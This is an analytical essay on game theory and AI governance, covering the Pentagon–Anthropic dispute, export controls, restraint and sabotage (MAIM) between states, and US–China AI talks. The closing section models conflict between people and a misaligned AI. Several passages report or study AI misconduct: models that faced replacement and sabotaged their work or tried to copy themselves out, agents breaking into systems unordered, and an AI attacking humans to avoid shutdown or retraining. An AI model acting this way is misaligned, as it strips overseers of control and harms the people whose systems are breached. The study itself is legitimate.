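The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage anything. The second law is broader and covers "any person" able to interfere with a system, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted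 in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The courts also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. In a 17 March statement, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or change it during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company could tamper with a future version. Lin was unconvinced because the department tests every new version before using it and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

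The appeals court found the department's fear reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Testing can't rule out unexpected refusals by any supplier's model, but Anthropic differed in having said openly that it did not want its model to do certain things.

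Whether the department was punishing Anthropic depends on what it would have done if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin thought the department would have acted differently. It had accepted the limits for two years, and Michael's risk memorandum listed Anthropic's increasingly "hostile" conduct in the press among its reasons. The majority in the other court thought the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting the terms. The timing doesn't show which view is right, because Amodei refused the terms and criticised them in the same public statement.

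The way the department made its finding weakens its case. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and dated it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The department, like OpenAI's board under the original AGI clause, was deciding whether an event had occurred that would strengthen its own position.

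### What the courts could settle

The two courts decided only how severely the government could penalise Anthropic for refusing, not who should control the military uses of Claude. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier, and neither ruling required Anthropic to sell Claude without its limits. The courts could therefore change only the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

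Nash's bargaining formula shows why that matters. Suppose a contract would bring the two sides benefits worth 10 in total, which they can divide by adjusting the terms. If they would simply part ways without a deal, each would get 0, and the formula gives them 5 each. If the department can instead impose a penalty that leaves Anthropic worse off by 8 and itself by 2, the formula gives Anthropic 2 and the department 8. If Anthropic then has an even chance of getting a court to cancel its penalty, its expected loss without a deal falls to 4, and its share of the deal rises to 4.

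A second law reduces that protection. If either law is enough to impose the whole penalty, Anthropic has to win both cases. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once". If Anthropic has an even chance in each case and the outcomes are independent, it has a 25% chance of winning both, and its share falls to 3.

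The penalty that survived is much smaller than the one Hegseth announced. The department can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it, and contractors can use it for their other customers.

Anthropic could also afford to refuse. It told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November, more than 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement with the department. A small company that depended on military contracts would probably have signed. The formula assumes that both sides will give up anything for enough in return, but Anthropic did not treat its two limits that way.

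The courts had mixed success as a signal for both sides to follow. The government appealed against Lin's March order but did not ask for an emergency stay, and Anthropic pursued its objections through further appeals. But the D.C. Circuit did not rule until 210 days after Hegseth's announcement, when the department's original 180-day period for removing Claude had already ended. A court would be too slow to settle a disagreement between a commander and a supplier during an operation.

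The courts also give the government an advantage in national security cases. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war. Steptoe says the court resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour for similar reasons. A signal about who yields, such as a court ruling, can work even when the odds are uneven, as long as both sides know the odds and still prefer to follow it. But a developer that expects to lose whenever the government cites national security has less reason to rely on a contract that limits what the government can do.

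The litigation was still going on in late November. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, based on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

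Neither side has yielded so far. Anthropic has kept its limits, and Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which would be broader restrictions than the two limits in the court records. The department also lost a model it evidently found hard to replace at once, since CNBC reported that it had kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

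### The export order of June 2026

In the Pentagon dispute the government wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on Claude, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department wanted tighter limits on who could use the company's models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft published without peer review, describes the department's directive, which required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States.

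The department acted under its power to control exports. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied to people in the United States. The stated concern was cyber security, which Woodward and Rogoyski link to Anthropic's report that an early version of its strongest model had, without human help, found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and web browsers.

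Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a briefing from that month in which the law firm Mayer Brown reported that the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. That authorisation partly reopened access, but it does not show when or on what terms everyone else got the models back.

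Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand for months but withdrew its models at short notice in June, perhaps partly because the two demands were legally different. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to sign a contract, which it could refuse. The Commerce Department ordered it to stop supplying the models without a licence, and a company that ignores such an order breaks the law. Governments generally find it easier to stop a company from doing something than to make it cooperate. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have let him compel Anthropic, but he did not do so.

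The export order is harder to classify than the ultimatum. Export law existed before the dispute and applies to every American company, so in a sense the government had final authority under a known rule. But the government also decided that the rule now covered these models, and Anthropic had no say in the timing. If a rule binds one side and the other can invoke it whenever it likes, the result is close to coercion, even when the order is lawful and the danger is real.

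The allied users had even less influence, since they had no part in the decision. How much they could do without the American models depended on alternatives such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. But an ally that turned to Kimi K3 would be relying on a model from America's main rival.

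Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models available as a fallback. A guarantee would face the commitment problem, because the United States would be most tempted to break it when a new model seemed too dangerous to share abroad. Its allies might then need that model to defend their own networks.

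## A leading state: promises of restraint and threats of sabotage

Allies that lose access to American models can turn to other models, even if these are worse. A hostile state that expects America to use a powerful AI system against it may instead attack before the system is ready. The leading state can try to prevent this by promising restraint, its rival can threaten to sabotage the system, or the two can share it.

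### Why a rival might attack first

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that an expected shift in power can lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about the other. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 a year for six years, and B is about to build powerful AI but A is not. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.5. If they fight once B has its AI, A wins with probability 0.1. The winner keeps the whole prize for the remaining years, and the war leaves each side 0.1 worse off in each of those years.

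If A fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, or 2.4 over six years. If A waits, B will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 a year by fighting, so B will never concede more than 0.2 a year. Without war, A can get at most the whole prize this year and 0.2 in each of the next five, a total of 2.0, so A attacks. Over T years, A can expect 0.4T from war and at most 1 + 0.2(T − 1) from peace, so war is better for A whenever T is more than four.

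Both sides would do better under a different deal. If B gave A the whole prize this year and slightly more than 0.28 a year afterwards, A would get more than the 2.4 it expects from war, and B would get almost 3.6 instead of 2.4. B would promise this today. But once B had its AI, it could get 0.8 a year by fighting instead of the 0.72 it would get under the deal. A can foresee this, so it can't rely on the promise.

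A could believe B's promise if breaking it would make B lose more than the 0.4 it would gain (0.08 a year for five years). If the advantage from AI lasted 20 years, the penalty would have to be at least 3.2. The longer the advantage is likely to last, the more B has to put at stake.

### Costs that make a promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could promise restraint. They focus on a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way on everything that matters and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will give any country this much power, because the leader would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But a rival might start a war if it believed that the United States was about to gain such an advantage and would use it to "trample" the rival, meaning to threaten its survival.

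They define restraint as deciding not to trample rivals even if doing so becomes easy. They argue that this is in America's own interest, since a war with another great power would be terrible even for the winner. Although private companies build the technology, the government would have to make the promise, because rivals may not distinguish much between the two. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as evidence of American state power.

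Talk alone will not convince a frightened rival, so Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification to consider four kinds of cost that could make a promise more credible.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does it depend on keeping the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later | Yes, it pays only for a breach | Reputation lost by breaking a public pledge |
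| **Sunk** | Now | No | Mobilising troops |
| **Installment** | Later | No | Maintaining a base abroad |
| **Reducible** | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets left with a third party |

Suppose that dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one, and that each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would give up as much as 20 to convince the rival of its good intentions, because avoiding the war saves it 20. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 120, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 by breaking its word. Neither sunk costs nor installment costs can therefore distinguish the two, since any cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one.

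Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the leader loses the money only if it breaks the promise. With a penalty of 120, an aggressive leader would end up with −20 if it attacked and 0 if it did not, so it would hold back. The rival still would not know which kind of leader it faced, but it would no longer need to. In general, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination.

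Reputation is unlikely to be worth that much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country seemed to benefit, and other governments could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. More generally, a penalty that looks enormous today may look small to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem.

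Promises of restraint also face the type-shift problem. Today's leaders may be sincere, but others will replace them, and power may change the ones who stay. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It will hold back only if it thinks the chance that America turns aggressive and tramples it is no more than 20/100, or 20%.

Patell and Guest say that a change of leaders could undo even a promise backed by a penalty. In their model, though, the penalty is already large enough to restrain an aggressive leader, so it doesn't matter if a restrained leader becomes aggressive. The promise would fail only if the new leaders valued domination enough to accept the penalty. Changes of leadership matter more for assurances that rest on the character of the people in office.

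### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

The rival has to estimate how likely it is that AI could give anyone such an advantage, that America would be the one to get it, and that America would misuse it. If the rival is certain of the first two, America has to persuade it that the chance of misuse is below 20% to get it to hold back. If the rival thinks each of the first two is only 50% likely, the chance that all three are true is a quarter of the chance of misuse, so it will hold back even if it puts the chance of misuse at 79%.

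Patell and Guest consider this kind of doubt much more realistic than certainty, and it is their main reason for optimism. Modest measures could be enough to keep a rival from attacking. And a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs the promise to hold only until then.

But the doubt may not last. If AI keeps improving and the rival comes to think each of the first two claims 90% likely, the limit on the third falls from 80% to about 25%. America would then have to be much more convincing, just when it had more to gain from breaking its promise. Measures that work now could give a false sense of security unless America uses the time to put stronger ones in place.

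### What America could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures because they expect each to be too weak alone. Diplomacy could help, even though America could give private assurances without meaning them. If officials meet often, the rival regularly gets newer evidence about American aims, and America gets a chance to find out whether the rival believes its promises.

Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. A model trained on such a document might refuse to help with an attack that violated another country's sovereignty. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on Claude, so a foreign government would have little reason to think that such a clause could hold back the American military.

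Congress could also make a surprise attack harder to order. Presidents have ordered air strikes without its approval, for example in Libya in 2011 and against Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before any "significant armed conflict", which it defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within a week, so a new law would need a different definition. It would also need to cover covert action, which a president can sometimes disclose to only eight members of Congress.

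The president could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and the Pentagon could let more members of Congress examine secret weapons programmes that use AI. These steps might alarm a rival instead of reassuring it. For example, if the Pentagon announced strict new controls on AI-derived weapons, other countries might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

### Removing the option to attack

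A promise would be completely convincing if America could no longer break it. Patell and Guest call measures that make a promise unbreakable "foreclosure guarantees". For example, America could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have them but refuse to use them whatever the operator asks.

Engineers do not know how to do either reliably. Users regularly get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and a generally capable model will probably acquire dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A rival would need proof about every powerful system it knew of, and proof that there were no secret ones. Even a harmless system could make discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a less restrained successor. Preventing such a successor would mean fixing an AI's goals so firmly that each generation passed them on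 to the next. This would itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

Patell and Guest also describe three more speculative mechanisms.

America could put something valuable in escrow with a third party, and lose it if it broke its promise of restraint. If it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. The most promising asset is therefore one that America could use without taking it back. It could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked someone. But the chips would have to be worth at least as much to America as domination, and an America with powerful AI might be able to retake them by force.

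**Active shields**, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal and neither side could fool them. America might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and its rival might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler rule would disable a missile whenever it entered a certain country's airspace. The missile would then need to detect only its own location, which is easier to establish than who started a war.

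Under automatic degradation, a first strike by America would damage or lock some of its own assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if any party reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival could try to cripple America by faking evidence of an American attack, so heavier penalties would require more reliable evidence.

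Patell and Guest think America is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they are not sure that it should. So the mechanisms that best fit their theory are the furthest from being adopted. Congress or the president could adopt other measures next year, but those would do little to change what a determined leading state would gain by breaking its word.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

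A rival that doesn't trust these promises could try to stop the leader from finishing its system. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the approach mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

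The rival threatens to sabotage any attempt by one state to dominate through AI, and to escalate in stages. It might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The clearest example of such an attempt is a project in which AI systems do AI research with little human help, since that could turn a small lead into a very large one before anyone else could react.

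Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter a leading state because its rival would have strong reason to act. The leader could use the system to dominate the rival, or it could lose control of the system, which may then harm everyone. A state that feared for its survival might well risk an attack on a data centre. The leader, expecting others to wreck its project, would not begin it. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was still worried about losing control in November 2026. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

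Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but sabotage has to succeed before the leader finishes its project, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore later threats. Suppose the leader would gain 100 by completing the project and lose 50 if sabotage destroyed it. It will be deterred only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above two thirds. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of then stopping it, the combined chance is 64%, and the leader goes ahead. Raising the chance of noticing to 90% raises the combined chance to 72%, which is enough to make the leader give up.

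Visibility is therefore one of the main points of dispute. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot reveal a better training method. A rival could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal the same year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without perfect monitoring. The example partly supports them. The rival doesn't have to notice every project, but if its attacks work 80% of the time, it still has to notice more than 83% of projects.

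Critics also fear escalation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a state might attack because it believed it could keep the fighting limited, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. They think non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, since a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. But the victim might not respond as the attacker hoped. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage of escalation, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

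In 2026, OpenAI's agents made this worry more concrete when they broke into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government data portal, without anyone ordering them to. Writing in November about a similar incident between America and China, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" (quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). If each government already expected sabotage, such an accident would be especially easy to misread.

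The red line is also hard to draw. AI can take over research one task at a time, so there may be no day on which a project clearly becomes a bid for dominance. A rival that draws the line early has to threaten war over ordinary commercial work, but waiting may leave it too late to stop the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard fully automated AI research as the most important thing to prevent, and they want states to discuss the limits beforehand. But in September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already doing more of the work of building its successors, and no government is known to have declared how much of that work it would allow AI to do.

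Experts also disagree about whether states would attack. According to Patell and Guest, Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider preventive war most likely, and *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) is among the works that describe it as least likely. If preventive war is unlikely, the world is safer than MAIM assumes, but the threat of sabotage is also less believable.

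Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust through restraint, which researchers at the think tanks RAND and CSIS also explored in early 2026. Even a threat of sabotage needs some trust to work, because the leader has a reason to stay below the red line only if it believes that its rival will then leave it alone.

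MAIM is coercion in the sense used so far, because the leader yields to avoid the harm its rival can do. A red line would be closer to a yielding convention if both states had accepted it beforehand and it applied equally to whichever was ahead. It would still depend on each side remaining able to carry out the threat, and a leader that learned to hide or protect its data centres would have less and less reason to respect the red line.

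### Giving the rival a share

The leader could also make the shift in power smaller. In the first example, A attacks because its chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 10%. Suppose that B shares enough technology or control to keep A's later chance at x. B could then get (1 − x) − 0.1 a year by fighting, so the most it would concede is x + 0.1. If B also gave A the whole prize in the first year, A would do at least as well from peace as from war when

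1 + 5(x + 0.1) ≥ 2.4,

which means that x must be at least 0.18. B can remain much stronger than A and still avoid a war. If the prize lasted 20 years, x would have to be about 0.27, and it would never have to exceed 0.3 however long the prize lasted. A leading state might find this much easier to accept than giving up its lead.

A share of control protects the rival better than a share of the profits. A leader that promises 20% of the income from its AI can stop paying once it no longer fears anyone. If the rival can block certain uses of the system, such as developing new weapons, it can withhold its consent when the leader breaks its word. Vetoes built into hardware could give the rival this power as long as the leader depended on the chips they covered. The leader would need to give up this control before it became dominant, and the rival would still have to trust that the leader had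 no second system. The Baruch Plan failed over a similar dispute about who would give up its advantages first.

A leading state might persuade a rival to leave the race by sharing discoveries, and in some conditions nobody would need to check that the rival had left. Suppose a lagging state can pay 3 for an AI programme with a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 20. Losing is worth nothing, so the state expects to gain 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1 and joins the race. Now suppose the leader shares discoveries, such as medicines and industrial processes, that are worth 8 to the lagging state even if it never builds powerful AI. Winning would then add only 12 to what it already has, and 0.2 × 12 is 2.4, which is less than the programme would cost. The lagging state therefore stays out, and it has no reason to race in secret either.

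The leader can gain from this too. If it had an 80% chance of winning the race, it could expect 16, but with no competitor it would be sure of 20. It should therefore be willing to share if it gives up less than 4 by doing so, even before counting the added safety of having more time.

If the leader shared discoveries that raised the other state's chance of winning from 20% to more than 25%, that state would again have reason to race, so medicines are safer to share than training methods. But medicines will not remove a fear of domination, which may be the lagging state's main reason for racing. The leader might also stop sharing once the other state had closed its programme and fallen too far behind to restart it. The lagging state would then have neither the technology nor a way to punish the leader. To guard against this, it might sensibly keep a small programme running.

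### A race that neither side may want

These approaches assume that a state would want to win the race if it could, an assumption that Katzke and Futerman question. In November 2024 a congressional commission had recommended that America pursue artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the usual premises for such a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

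They argue that on those premises racing itself threatens survival. A rival that sees what is coming has reason to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader has to control a hastily built system that can defeat great powers. If the leader keeps control, the few people in charge of the system may become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. This is the structure of Stag Hunt, and example payoffs look like this, with A's first:

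| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better if p is above 50%. Better information could therefore be enough to prevent a race between states that are both willing to stop. If racing alone were worth 2.8 instead of 2, p would have to be above 83%. If it were worth 4, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each state would race even if it were sure the other would hold back.

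So the argument depends on how governments value winning. The danger to democracy is probably its weakest reason for leaders to stop racing, because they would hold the new power themselves. An authoritarian government may not object to concentrated power at all. The danger of losing control applies to everyone, but governments differ in how seriously they take it.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy. But in 2026, the same laboratories use the same kinds of chips to serve ordinary customers and to develop their most advanced systems. Patell and Guest expect that ruling out secret projects would require intrusive checks on computing power throughout the United States. A trust dilemma is still easier to solve than a Prisoner's Dilemma,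 but the two governments would need to know much more about each other's projects than they do now.

### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States began formal talks on AI in September 2026. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first dialogue had taken place during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

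At a summit in Washington a day or so later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and continue the dialogue. The White House promised another meeting by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two sides' accounts differed even on the name. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

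Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Their governments' accounts of what they have agreed since September overlap only in part:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | Guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings; comparing ways to test models before release | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
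| **Incident channel** | A direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| **Human control** | No major military operation without a human involved | AI must always remain under human control |

The American description of the dialogue comes from a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He announced the military understanding ten days later on CNBC. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

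China has not confirmed that much. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and VOA found no mention of the military understanding in the written statements released after the talks. The understanding would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not explain what counts as a major operation, or whether a human would have to approve each strike rather than just the operation as a whole. Without these details, neither government could show that the other had broken the understanding.

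The incident channel may be more useful, because it addresses the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Its trigger is still unsettled. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, since a government that reports an accident reveals something about what its systems can do.

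Neither government has announced anything that obliges it to slow down, stop a project or give the other a say in one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. On 16 November, three days before he met Xi, his Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected. Chan told reporters that a treaty resembling arms control was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

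It is also unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that seems to have been separate from their officials' dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the presidents met, still described the next round as due that month. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, but neither government is known to have announced a result.

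## When one of the parties is the AI

In their talks, American and Chinese officials both spoke of keeping AI under human control. Some scholars consider a future in which people and a capable AI with different goals dispute that control. In their proposals, the two are distrustful parties who must either fight or agree on terms. Such systems are hypothetical, and the reasoning depends on assumptions about the AI's preferences.

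In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein assume an AI that pursues goals partly at odds with its owner's and anticipates what people will do. It might win or lose a fight with people. It need not be conscious, as long as it acts as if it had goals and responds to incentives. They cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their work or tried to copy themselves to other servers. These tests show that models can behave this way in a staged situation, but game theory also requires preferences that stay fairly stable from one situation to the next. In the experiments with repeated games, a change of prompt often changed how a model played, which gives some reason to doubt that models have such stable preferences.

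### Why both sides would attack

In Salib and Goldstein's starting model, each side chooses whether to attack the other or ignore it. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The payoffs are as follows, with the AI's first:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
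|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack the AI, it gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither side would follow a rule that required it to yield.

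The numbers are invented, but Salib and Goldstein base their order on current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, if it can. Courts and police would support the company, so the AI would expect people in general to oppose it. Neither side could safely stop partway through a conflict, because the loser might recover and strike back. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects people to shut it down.

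Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce Chicken or a Stag Hunt, and they chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. If the two sides depended on each other so heavily that an unanswered attack brought the attacker less than the 3,000 it would get from mutual peace, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. They would then need only enough trust to leave each other alone.

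### Why a promise is not enough

People could promise not to delete the AI or change its goals while still making it work for them, so that in effect the AI always yields. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

This result is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, and the 5,000 available is enough for both. If an unanswered attack were more destructive and left only 3,999, no division would work.

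The AI might also doubt the promise. Every protection for the AI requires people to give something up, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later. If they expected the AI to become stronger, they might want to disable it while they still could. An AI that foresaw this would attack first. A formal contract not to fight would not help, because if one side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it, or nobody left to bring a case.

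### Rights that make trade possible

Salib and Goldstein think small promises can work where a large one fails. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, all of which companies already have.

Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If both sides deliver, each gets 3. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither delivers, there is no trade and each gets 1. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so without an enforceable contract they don't trade.

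If the AI can make contracts, the victim of a breach can sue. In Salib and Goldstein's example, damages and legal costs reduce the payoff from cheating to 2, so both sides honor the contract and each get 3. The contract is enforceable because the court will still exist after a breach. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage stops people from getting better terms by threatening to destroy the AI.

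The two sides can then trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends all trade and gains the attacker at most 5,000. A peaceful party that gains 3 per trade has 5,001 after 1,667 trades, so if both expect to trade at least that often, each does better by trading than by attacking. Unlike the earlier promise, repeated trade would also give people a reason to respect the AI's rights, since withdrawing them would end a profitable relationship.

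Salib and Goldstein do not discount later gains, and say that doing so would generally just mean more trades were needed. But sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If the relationship has a chance c of ending after each trade, a party can expect to gain a total of 3/c from trading. That is more than 5,000 only if c is below 0.06%. If c is 0.1%, the expected total is 3,000, however long the parties hope to continue. For parties that trade once a day, 0.06% per trade means a risk of about 20% a year that the relationship will end. Parties that trade more often can tolerate a higher yearly risk. The number of trades therefore matters less than how much they are worth each year compared with what a party could seize by attacking.

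Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it is sure enough that the other will. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each, a party should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade. If trade is worth 9,000, a 20% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think passing a law would help, because it would show the AI that people understood the gains from peace and meant to pursue them.

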